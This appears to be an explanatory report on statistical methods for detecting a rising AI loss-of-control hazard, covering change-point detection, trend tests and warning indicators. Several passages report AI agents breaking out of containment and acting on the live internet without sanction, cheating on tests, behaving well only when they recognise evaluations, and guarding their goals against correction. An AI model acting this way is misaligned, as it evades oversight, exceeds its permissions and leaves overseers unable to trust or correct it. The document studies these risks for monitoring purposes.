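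*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if a Weibull curve fitted to all tasks together has k = 0.6, the true shape within each task could be any value from 0.6 upward, including values that give a constant or rising hazard. When Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53. Hamilton's estimates are therefore not evidence that the hazard falls within a task.

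Running an agent twice on the same task provides the missing information. Both runs face the same difficulty, so the chance that both succeed is exp(-2 × Z × H(t)), which equals the chance of one success on a task with twice the cumulative hazard. That task is twice as long if the hazard is constant, 1.4 times as long if k is 2, and 3.2 times as long if k is 0.6. We can therefore find k by comparing the success curve for one run with the curve for both runs succeeding.

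Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that the runs of one of METR's agents at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. With METR's data, Zhao found no model whose hazard clearly fell within tasks. In the older of two data releases, the hazard appeared to rise for all five frontier models, with 95 percent ranges that excluded a constant rate. In the newer release, the same was true of nine of ten models, but of none when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had actually timed people.

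The method also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the first 24 steps of a 48-step chain matched a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains but only 573 of 800 on the long ones. With gpt-oss-20b, another open-weight model, lengthening the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused the largest part of the drop. If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start, the apparent rise in hazard could be an illusion too.

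Human minutes may be a distorted scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. The hazard per human minute would then look low between 2 and 30 minutes for reasons unrelated to how an agent's work unfolds. METR also had to use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29 percent of the tasks.

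Differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to explain the declining hazard that Hamilton and Ord saw, and the repeated runs show no sign that the hazard falls within a task. It could still be constant or rising. In Zhao's 48-step chains, hazard built up faster in the second half than in the first for at least some chains, but the experiments cover only two small models and one artificial kind of task.

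### Data that could separate the explanations

If each system can fail only once, frailty and a hazard that falls within each system can fit the data equally well. Suppose all the agents in the first example were identical, and each one's hazard fell from 11 to 3.9 percent a month along the path in the table. Their failure dates would have the same distribution as those in the mixed population. Observing a million more agents would make the curve more precise but would not show which explanation was right.

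Covariates help detect frailty only in theory. If capability multiplies every system's hazard by a constant, frailty can be detected because it makes the observed hazard ratio shrink over time. But the ratio would also shrink if the effect of capability actually weakened, so Balan and Putter consider the theoretical result of little practical use.

For an irreversible loss of control, only one world is at risk, so its frailty merges with the baseline hazard. Safe years lower the estimate of that frailty without making the world safer.

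For precursors, repeated failures are the most direct test. The company in the example could restart failed agents unchanged instead of withdrawing them. In the mixed population, the average rate would then stay at 11 percent a month, and about 22 percent of agents would fail at least three times in the first year. If all agents were alike and their hazard fell with age, the rate would still drop to 3.9 percent a month, and only about 5 percent of agents would fail at least three times. The company would have to clear each agent's memory of the failure, since agents in Vaid's experiments were more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat.

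Grouped data can show how much of the frailty is shared. Each record would need to identify the model, developer, operator and triggering fault for an analyst to check whether failures cluster by model or by operator. Balan and Putter warn that when groups are small, the effects of frailty may still be hard to tell apart from those of changing hazard ratios.

The time of failure within a run matters too. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records which of 20 steps an agent is on when it first makes a claim that ends the episode, and counts agents that never make one as surviving to step 20. Repeating each episode many times would distinguish episodes that are hard throughout from ones where the hazard changes between steps. Zhao recommends that benchmark designers also record whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and run the same task at two lengths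 to test whether extra length makes the early steps harder.

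## Detecting that the rate has changed

A company that logs every failure of its AI agents still has to notice when those failures become more frequent. It can look for such a change point live, by checking each new count as it arrives and deciding whether to raise an alarm, or retrospectively, by searching a finished record for change points. A live alarm can prompt someone to act, but it has to rely on the few counts recorded since the change. Retrospective analysis can use all the data from before and after a change, but its results usually come too late to prevent anything.

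Methods also differ in the kind of change they detect. Many assume that the rate jumps from one value to another, as it might when a company releases a new model. A rate that climbs steadily has no single moment of change, and engineers have separate tests for such trends.

### A running sum for a doubled rate

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is one of the standard live methods in a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. Suppose a company's agents normally escape from their test environments twice a month, and the company wants to know if the rate has risen to four. If escapes follow a Poisson distribution, a month with x escapes is 2^x × e^-2 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. The logarithm of this ratio is 0.693x - 2. Dividing by 0.693 gives x - 2.885, so the company can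 keep this running sum:

W_n = max(0, W_(n-1) + x_n - 2.885)

When escapes average two a month, the sum falls by 0.885 a month on average and stays near its floor of zero. When they average four, it rises by 1.115. Without the floor, a long quiet period would build up a large negative balance, which would offset the increases from the first bad months. The company raises an alarm when the sum reaches 5.

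In the table, the true rate shifts in month 4. The last two columns show related methods.

| Month | Escapes | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts | Probability that the rate has shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.115 | 1.67 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.115 | 3.73 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.230 | 20.5 | 17% |
| 6 | 4 | 4.345 | 46.5 | 32% |
| 7 | 6 | 7.460 | 412 | 81% |

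The CUSUM raises the alarm in month 7. No single month looks extreme, since a rate of two escapes a month produces a month with six or more about once every 60 months. A rule that raised the alarm only when a single month had at least seven escapes would not have raised it at any point.

CUSUM uses the starting month that best fits a shift. The Shiryaev-Roberts method adds up the evidence for every possible starting month:

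T_n = (1 + T_(n-1)) × 2^x × e^-2

*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) found that CUSUM is better at limiting the worst-case detection delay, while Shiryaev-Roberts has a shorter average delay if the change comes long after monitoring began. Someone monitoring AI agents has little reason to prefer either, because other uncertainties are much larger than the difference between them.

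The last column comes from Shiryaev's Bayesian version, which here assumes a 1 percent chance each month that the shift occurs. Its output is easier to act on, but someone has to choose that probability.

All three methods need each count to cover the same amount of exposure. If agent hours double, the company should subtract 5.77 a month instead of 2.885, or it will mistake the increase in use for an increase in danger.

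### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold catches a real shift sooner but produces more false alarms. Xie and colleagues give an approximation for the best achievable delay when false alarms are rare:

delay = ln(A) / D

A is the average number of months between false alarms when nothing has changed. D is the average evidence that each month provides after the shift, measured by the logarithm of the probability ratio. For Poisson counts that rise from λ0 to λ1 a month,

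D = λ1 × ln(λ1 / λ0) - (λ1 - λ0)

For a rise from two to four events a month, D is 0.773. At one false alarm per 100 months, the delay is ln(100) / 0.773, or about six months. With ten times as many events, D is ten times as large and the delay is under a month.

| Months between false alarms | CUSUM threshold | Delay, 2 to 4 a month | Delay, 20 to 40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.0 months | 0.3 months |
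| 100 | 6.64 | 6.0 months | 0.6 months |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.9 months | 0.9 months |
| 10,000 | 13.29 | 11.9 months | 1.2 months |

These thresholds are conservative because they guarantee at least the stated interval between false alarms. The threshold of 5 in the example guarantees only 32 months. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds three months of delay at the lower counts. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. A rise from two to three would take about 21 months at one false alarm per 100 months.

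In Gan's 18-month takeoff, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. If escapes doubled at the start of those three months, the alarm would sound about six months later, three months after takeoff ended. If escapes rose tenfold instead, it would sound within the first month, provided the company counted escapes weekly or daily.

The timing is less bad if escapes rise with the hazard from the beginning. If they start at two a month and stay proportional to Gan's rate, they would double before month 6, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 6.64 would typically raise an alarm around month 9, halfway through takeoff. This depends entirely on escapes continuing to track the hazard.

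### When nobody knows the new rate

CUSUM needs a rate before the change and a rate after it. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, drop this requirement by tracking the run length, which is the time since the last change point. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them when a count arrives. With a 1 percent chance of a change each month, the steps are:

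1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new count is, given only the earlier counts in that run.
2. Multiply this by the run length's current probability. Assign 99 percent of the result to a run that is one month longer and 1 percent to a new run of length zero.
3. Divide all the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Add the new count to each run's record and wait for the next month.

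For Poisson counts with a gamma prior, a run's record is just its number of months and its total number of events. Adams and MacKay use "hazard function" to mean the chance of a change point, not the chance of a catastrophe.

A change is harder to detect when the rates are unknown. If the prior carries as much information as three escapes in one month, the seven counts in the example give only about an 8 percent probability that the rate has changed, compared with 81 percent when both rates were known. Seven months are too few to establish the normal rate. If sixty months with exactly two escapes each had come first, the probability of a change in the last seven months would be roughly 40 percent. A company that starts counting escapes only when it becomes worried will therefore lack the earlier counts that make a change easier to detect.

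### Finding breaks in a finished record

In a finished record, the number of breaks is usually unknown too. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) introduced PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which finds the division of a record that minimises the total misfit of its segments plus a penalty β for each break. Without the penalty, every additional break would improve the fit, and the best division would make almost every month its own segment.

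PELT works forward through the record. The lowest cost up to month t is

F(t) = minimum over s < t of [F(s) + C(s+1 to t) + β]

Here s is a candidate for the last break before t, F(s) is the lowest cost up to s, and C is the cost of treating everything after s as one segment. The calculation starts with F(0) = -β, so the first segment carries no penalty. Once F(s) + C(s+1 to t) exceeds F(t), a break at t will always give a lower cost than a break at s, so PELT discards s for good, which saves time without changing the answer.

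For Poisson counts, a segment with S events in n months has a score of -2 × S × ln(S/n), leaving out terms that are the same for every division. Lower scores are better. The seven months of escapes score -63.65 as one segment and -67.53 when split after month 3, an improvement of 3.88. The Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty, adds ln(7), or 1.95, for each extra parameter. If the new rate is the only extra parameter, the improvement exceeds the penalty and PELT finds a break. If the date of the break also counts as a parameter, the penalty is 3.89, and PELT finds no break.

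With so few data, the penalty determines which breaks are found, so analysts should report how the breaks change as they vary it. PELT's speed hardly matters for a few years of monthly counts. Its exactness matters more, because the older, widely used method of repeatedly splitting a record in two can miss the best division.

### Tests for a steady trend

Engineers who test machines usually have exact failure times and want to know whether the machine is getting better or worse. The Laplace test compares the average failure time with the midpoint of the test. For n failures at times t_i in a test of length T,

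U = (average of t_i - T/2) / (T / √(12n))

If the rate is constant, U is roughly a standard normal variable. A large positive value means that failures bunch towards the end, so the rate has been rising.

The power-law process, also known as the Crow-AMSAA model, describes the trend itself. In NIST's *NHPP power law*, the expected number of failures by time t and the failure rate at time t are

M(t) = a × t^b and m(t) = a × b × t^(b-1)

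The rate falls if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1, and rises if b is above 1. The usual estimate of b is n / Σ ln(T/t_i). Twice this sum is the Military Handbook statistic, which follows a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom if the rate is constant.

A case study in NIST's *Duane plots* shows how much the choice of statistical test matters. A prototype failed ten times in 1,500 hours, at hours 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478, while engineers fixed the cause of each failure. The Laplace statistic is -1.33, and a constant failure rate would produce a value this low about 9 percent of the time. The Military Handbook statistic is 37.2, against an expected 20, and a constant rate would produce a value this high about 1 percent of the time. With b estimated at 0.54, the prototype was failing about once every 279 hours by the end, compared with an average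 of once every 150 hours over the whole test.

Reading the same record backwards turns the improvement into a deterioration of the same size. The Laplace statistic becomes +1.33, but the Military Handbook statistic is 17.6, which is no sign of a trend. The Military Handbook test gives most weight to failures near the start and is the best test for a power-law trend. The Laplace test is best for a rate that grows or shrinks exponentially, so it suits an AI hazard that doubles at regular intervals. Even so, if the rate quadruples over the record, the Laplace test needs about 18 events for an even chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent level.

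Both tests assume that failures arrive independently, and *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* (2018) warns that such tests are sensitive to violations of this assumption. If agents copied one another and failed in batches of ten, the Laplace statistic would be about 3.2 times too large. The Lewis-Robinson test corrects for irregular gaps between failures by dividing the Laplace statistic by the gaps' relative variability.

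Pooling different systems can also create a false trend. If a company replaces a reliable model with an unreliable one, its total failure rate rises even though neither model has changed. *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* (Lindqvist, 2014) gives a pooled Military Handbook test that lets each system have its own constant rate. In its example, three systems had six failures in total. The test statistic was 8.89, compared with the 12 expected if the rates were constant, so there was no evidence that any system's rate was changing.

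### Baselines, late reports and hidden states

Epidemiologists watch for outbreaks in counts that rise and fall with the seasons, so they have to compare each count with what is normal for the time of year. European public health institutions commonly use the Farrington method, which Allévius and Höhle (2017) describe in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*. For a count in January, the method fits a trend to counts from the months around January in previous years, allowing more variation than a Poisson distribution would. It gives less weight to past outbreaks so that they don't inflate the baseline. It then calculates an upper limit for the new count and raises an alarm if the count exceeds it.

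Allévius and Höhle apply a simplified version to meningococcal disease in Germany. In January 2008 there were 13 cases of one type, below the limit of 21.1, so the method raised no alarm. A cruder rule sets the limit at three standard deviations above the recent average, which should produce a false alarm 0.135 percent of the time. The rule's actual false alarm rate was 0.68 percent with seven past counts averaging 7.1, and 9.5 percent with counts a quarter as large. Serious AI incidents are often this rare, so anyone who monitors them should use a distribution made for counts.

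According to *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), the Farrington method judges each period without accumulating evidence across periods, whereas a count-based CUSUM can detect sustained shifts. The two can be combined by using a seasonal baseline for the expected count and a CUSUM to measure departures from it. But there are hardly any comparable past years for AI agents, and the Farrington method includes a trend only if it has at least three years of data.

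Late reports require another adjustment. Suppose only 40 percent of a month's escapes are reported by the end of that month. A true rise from two to four would then look like 1.6, which is below the old rate. Dividing the count by 0.4 would correct the average, but each report would then count as 2.5 events, making the sum more erratic. It is better to keep the raw count and subtract 0.4 × 2.885, or 1.154, instead of 2.885. When later reports arrive, the company can recalculate the earlier months. If it used only the reports that arrived by the end of each month, detection would still take about 15 months instead of six.

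A hidden Markov model suits rates that can move back and forth. It assumes that the system is in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own rate, and has a fixed chance of switching between them each month. The model updates the probability of each state in two steps, first allowing for a possible switch and then applying the evidence from the new count. Shiryaev's method is the special case in which the system never returns to the lower rate. Allowing a 10 percent chance of return each month lowers the probability of being at the higher rate after month 7 from 81 to 74 percent. Once the record is complete, a backward pass revises each month's probabilities using later counts. Abraham and colleagues chose a hidden Markov model for self-driving cars because incidents rose and fell repeatedly, and PELT for deepfakes because they saw one lasting shift.

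### Coal mines and nuclear reactors

Statisticians often try new methods on a record of British coal-mining disasters that killed at least ten people between 1851 and 1962. The rate clearly fell in the late nineteenth century, and the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887 is an obvious candidate cause. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) divides the record after 1886 and 1947. The disaster rate was 3.25 a year in the first period, 1.15 in the second and 0.27 in the third.

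With those rates, the delay formula suggests that a live detector set to one false alarm per century would have needed about five years to detect the first fall. It would have taken longer on the actual yearly counts, which from 1887 to 1897 were 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 0. A CUSUM designed for a fall from 3.25 to 1.15 stays near zero until 1891 and raises its first alarm in 1897, ten years after the Act. This design uses rates that nobody could have known in 1887.

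The Bayesian online method also works less well without later data. *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) applied it to the yearly counts and found that the estimated run length jumped around when each estimate used only the data up to that year. It became stable once estimates used 15 or more later years, and with 25 or 30 it settled on year 41 of the record. The paper links this to the 1887 Act, but year 41 is 1891.

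The rate of coal-mining disasters may not have fallen suddenly, either. *Approximate simulation-free Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint models with dependence within segments* (2010) finds two change points most likely, but concludes from its fitted curve that a gradual decline is also defensible. If 112 years of coal-mining data can't show whether the decline was sudden or gradual, a few years of AI incidents are unlikely to show whether danger came with one release or accumulated over several.

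Nuclear accidents can be used to test for a change in rate because the number of operating reactors is known. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents and divided the yearly number that caused more than $20 million in damage by the number of reactors in operation. They compared one smooth trend from 1970 to 2014 with separate trends before and after Chernobyl in April 1986. The separate trends fitted better, scoring 159 against 165 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. This criterion penalises the extra trend but not the choice of date, which they made after seeing the data. Counting the date as one more parameter would raise the 159 to 161, which is still better than 165.

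*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) estimates that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70 percent after Chernobyl. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that by 2014 there were 0.002 to 0.003 costly accidents per reactor per year. They point out that when the rate has been falling, an average over the whole record overestimates the current rate. If the danger from AI has been rising, such an average would underestimate it.

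Accidents became less frequent, but disasters did not become smaller. Although the median loss from a costly accident fell from $283 million to $77 million after 1980, extreme losses became more common relative to ordinary ones. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 percent of all the damage in the record. Monitoring only the number of accidents would have shown an improvement and missed the change in their severity.

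### Misleading alarms and missing ones

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the nuclear industry improved safety and also reported more small events. The extra reports could explain part of the fall in the median cost. Disease surveillance has the same problem, since an apparent outbreak may only mean that doctors are testing more people. In the escape example, if the share of escapes that get reported doubles, the CUSUM raises the same alarm as it would if escapes themselves had doubled. No statistical method can distinguish a change in reporting from a change in the rate using the counts alone. A company that plants known failures could run a second CUSUM on the share of them it catches, and treat an alarm on both as a sign that detection has changed.

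Watching many series multiplies the false alarms. With 100 series and one false alarm per 100 months in each, a company would get about one false alarm a month. Keeping the total to one per 100 months would require a threshold of 13.29 for each series, which doubles the detection delay to about 12 months. Summing the series avoids this problem if they all shift at once, but makes a shift in only one harder to detect. If one of ten series doubles from two to four, the total rises only from 20 to 22, and detection takes about 48 months. Watching the ten separately, with the same overall rate of false alarms, takes about nine months. For cases in between, Xie and colleagues describe methods that assume a change affects a small, unknown share of the series.

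For some events, waiting for a pattern makes no sense. Allévius and Höhle note that a single case of Ebola is a serious threat, while only larger clusters of some food-borne infections prompt a public health response. An irreversible loss of control is a more extreme case, because the first event is the catastrophe. Suppose its hazard rises from 0.001 to 0.01 a month. Each catastrophe would add 2.3 to the evidence, and an alarm set to allow one false alarm per 100 months requires 4.6. It would take more than two catastrophes to detect the tenfold increase, so a statistical alarm has to monitor precursors instead.

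### The cost of waiting and the cost of stopping

The right threshold depends on how bad a needless stop is compared with a month of undetected danger. Let ρ be the monthly chance of a shift, C_stop the cost of a needless stop and C_delay the cost of each month's delay. The average monthly cost is approximately

C_stop / A + ρ × C_delay × ln(A) / D

This is lowest when A, the number of months between false alarms, equals D × C_stop / (ρ × C_delay). For a rise from two to four events and a 1 percent monthly chance of a shift, the results are:

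| Cost of a month's delay, compared with a needless stop | Best interval between false alarms | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 773 months | 8.6 months |
| Equal | 77 months | 5.6 months |
| Ten times | 7.7 months | 2.6 months |

If a month's delay is about 77 times as bad as a needless stop, the formula gives an alarm every month. The approximation is poor when alarms are that frequent, but it is reasonable to conclude that if delay is bad enough, the company should act before it has any evidence of a shift.

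The formula gives every month of delay the same penalty. If the hazard doubled each month after the shift, a six-month delay would add 63 times the first month's hazard instead of six times. Xie and colleagues mention work that penalises delay exponentially because undetected faults in aircraft or power grids can compound. With such a penalty, a company should accept more false alarms. It should also count the time between an alarm and an effective response as part of the delay, because Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) find in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid controls ineffective.

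People may stop investigating alarms that are too frequent. A company can reduce this problem by using a low threshold to trigger a minor response and a high threshold to trigger a more disruptive one. In the escape example, a threshold of 3.32 would have triggered an investigation in month 6, and a threshold of 6.64 would have stopped the agents in month 7. If the investigation had found that only the reporting had changed, the company could have avoided stopping the agents.

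## Choosing measurements that could warn early

An alarm can't sound before the measure it watches has moved, so the choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of statistical method. A good warning measure would pass five tests:

- It moves before the harm, with enough time left for people to notice and act.
- Someone has explained how a change in it would lead to a catastrophe.
- Someone measures it often and in the same way each time.
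- It doesn't depend on how much attention the press pays to AI.
- Companies can't easily change the measure without changing the danger.

The necessary lead time is the sum of several delays. Suppose a company calculates a figure every three months, takes a month to publish it, and needs another month to act on it. Even if one reading is enough for a warning, a change that begins just after a calculation can go five months without a response, which is longer than the most dangerous stage of Gan's takeoff.

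The tests also conflict. Capability rises long before any harm but is only loosely connected to catastrophe. Break-ins by AI agents are much closer to the harm, so they leave less time to respond. None of the measures discussed here passes all five tests.

### Capability scores and task time horizons

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses METR's time horizons to argue that progress is speeding up. The horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. However, its three examples suggest a slowdown, with the horizon doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three models from one company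 are too few to establish either trend.

Time horizons rise well before harm, and press coverage doesn't affect them. Longer horizons could plausibly lead to harm, since an AI system would probably have to carry out a long series of steps to escape human control. But greater skill can also make small failures rarer, so a longer horizon doesn't by itself imply a higher hazard.

Consistency is a bigger problem. METR's original estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes, and it has since grown by half although the model hasn't changed. METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. It could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. When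 capability reaches the upper limit of a measure, the results level off, which could look like a slowdown when a warning is most needed.

Capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one score, take longer to reach a ceiling than single benchmarks do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used such evidence to estimate that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

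An index of public models lags by however long companies hold their models back, and the lag would grow if they kept their strongest models for internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with one jump at Mythos. That pattern no longer fits once the internal models are included.

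### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

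This measure has a clearer causal link to risk than a capability score does. If AI speeds up research, each level of capability arrives sooner, so laws and human safety research have less time to catch up. People also see less of the work, and The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. And a model with a flaw in its goals might pass the flaw on to the successor it helps train.

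We can't tell from the latest figures how soon AI will lead most of the research. If we treat February's share as 1 percent and draw a straight line through the two estimates, the share reaches half in about February 2027. If the odds keep multiplying at the same rate, it passes half in October 2026. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that puts the date at mid-2027.

The figure is also easy to influence. Anthropic's own models supply the ratings, and a project that "Claude led under supervision" may not differ much from one that a person led with a lot of help. A company that wanted a lower figure could have an employee formally approve every plan. Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators from several organisations enough access to verify such measures, which would help.

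Surveys of staff productivity are a poor measure of how much AI is speeding up overall progress. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Even an accurate figure would be hard to convert into a pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would require about ten times the gain it had observed, or roughly a fortyfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold increase would be enough, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around eightfold. The same survey result could therefore mean hardly any acceleration or nearly a doubling.

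*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests less subjective measures, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour. Someone still has to collect this data, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It also warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

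### Containment failures

Containment failures are closer to a loss of control than any capability score is. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds: breaking into other systems, breaking out of a restricted environment, full escape, and infiltration as an insider. Break-ins and breakouts have already happened, while the other two remain hypothetical. It is better to count each kind separately, because a first full escape would matter far more than another break-in.

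Controlled tests can measure how often an event occurs in a known number of runs. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. That is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14 percent if the runs were independent. If the true rate doubled, another 122 runs would have only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant increase. The institute would also have to keep the challenge and the mix of models comparable between the two sets of runs.

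Better containment can lower the count of reported failures even if the models are no safer. Verma (2026) writes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the incidents of summer 2026, but argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with capability. A fall in reported failures over the next year might therefore mean that agents try less often, that more of their attempts fail, or that fewer are discovered. Companies could distinguish these explanations by recording attempts as well as successes.

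### Models that recognise tests or guard their goals

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can make a rising hazard look flat. Let u be the share of runs in which the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, c the share when it recognises one, and q the share of test runs that it recognises. Testers observe

measured rate = (1 - q) × u + q × c

Suppose the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, so c is zero. Its rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use doubles every year, but it also gets better at spotting tests.

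| Year | Misbehaviour in ordinary use | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour measured in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 8% | 75% | 2% |
| 3 | 16% | 87.5% | 2% |

A CUSUM on these test results would have no change to detect, and extra tests would only make the wrong figure more precise. Testers who knew q could divide the measured rate by 1 - q, but as q approaches 1, small errors in q cause large errors in the corrected rate. If they estimated q at 80 percent in year 3, they would calculate a rate of 10 percent instead of 16 percent.

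Real models show at least part of this pattern. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, in which models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being evaluated. This awareness reduced covert behaviour, and its absence increased it. The cheating rates that peralice measured suggest that this effect was much larger in Claude Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1.

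How often a model recognises tests is therefore worth tracking, because a rise would warn that other measures are becoming unreliable. Developers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but models don't always write down what influences them. A developer could also train a model not to mention tests, which would lower the measured rate without changing what the model recognises. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a monitored sample of ordinary work is harder to manipulate, provided the model can't tell which work is monitored.

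Goal guarding, in which a model tries to keep its goals from changing, could lead directly to loss of control because people might no longer be able to correct the model. In an older experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus preserved its existing goals by overwriting new instructions. In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

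These findings come from different models in different situations, so they don't form a trend. To measure one, a developer could put every new model through the same training episodes and publish the share of episodes in which it tries to influence its own training. The results could still be misleading if models recognise the test and behave differently.

### Monitoring and safety research

The hazard can also rise because protection weakens. Companies can measure monitoring coverage daily, and a drop may come before any failure, so it could give an early warning. But the share of activity that is protected can rise while the unprotected amount also grows. If a company raises the monitored share of agent hours from 90 to 95 percent while total hours quadruple, the unmonitored hours double.

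Monitoring coverage also doesn't show how many problems the monitors catch. When Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its claude.ai service, it found that having Claude review every code change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind them. This gives a partial estimate of Claude's catch rate for ordinary bugs, but it doesn't cover deliberate attempts to evade review.

Safety research is harder to judge. A company can report the share of compute it devotes to safety, but it can also change that share by relabelling projects. Nobody knows how much safety research lowers the hazard, so doubling the safety budget could improve the measure without lowering the hazard.

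### Warning levels and hazard rates

In a report published by the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method called Indications and Warning from intelligence agencies. An indicator is a behaviour that might signal an approaching loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour.

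The report combines the indications into a warning level:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No indications in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 (low) | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies that converge on one indicator |
| 3 (high) | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more indicators in one system |
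| 4 (severe) | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 (emergency) | Fundamentally compromised controls, ineffective correction and harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on today's level. But they write that all seven indicators had appeared across experiments, academic research and production systems, which seems to rule out levels 0 and 1 by their own definitions.

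Warning levels rank danger but don't estimate a hazard rate. Level 4 doesn't mean twice the danger of level 2, and adding up a year of levels doesn't give a cumulative hazard or a probability. The levels also aren't adjusted for exposure, so wider use alone can raise the level even if failures per hour of use stay the same. The scheme has no rule for when an old indication stops counting, so it isn't clear how a level could fall.

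One advantage of levels is that a single incident of a new kind can raise the level immediately, while a statistical alarm for rare events may need months of counts. Governments and companies could agree in advance on what to do at each level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond, so governments and companies would have to act early. To convert levels into rates, someone would have to estimate the chance of losing control within a year at each level, and for now those estimates would be opinions.

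### A backward test on the July 2026 break-in

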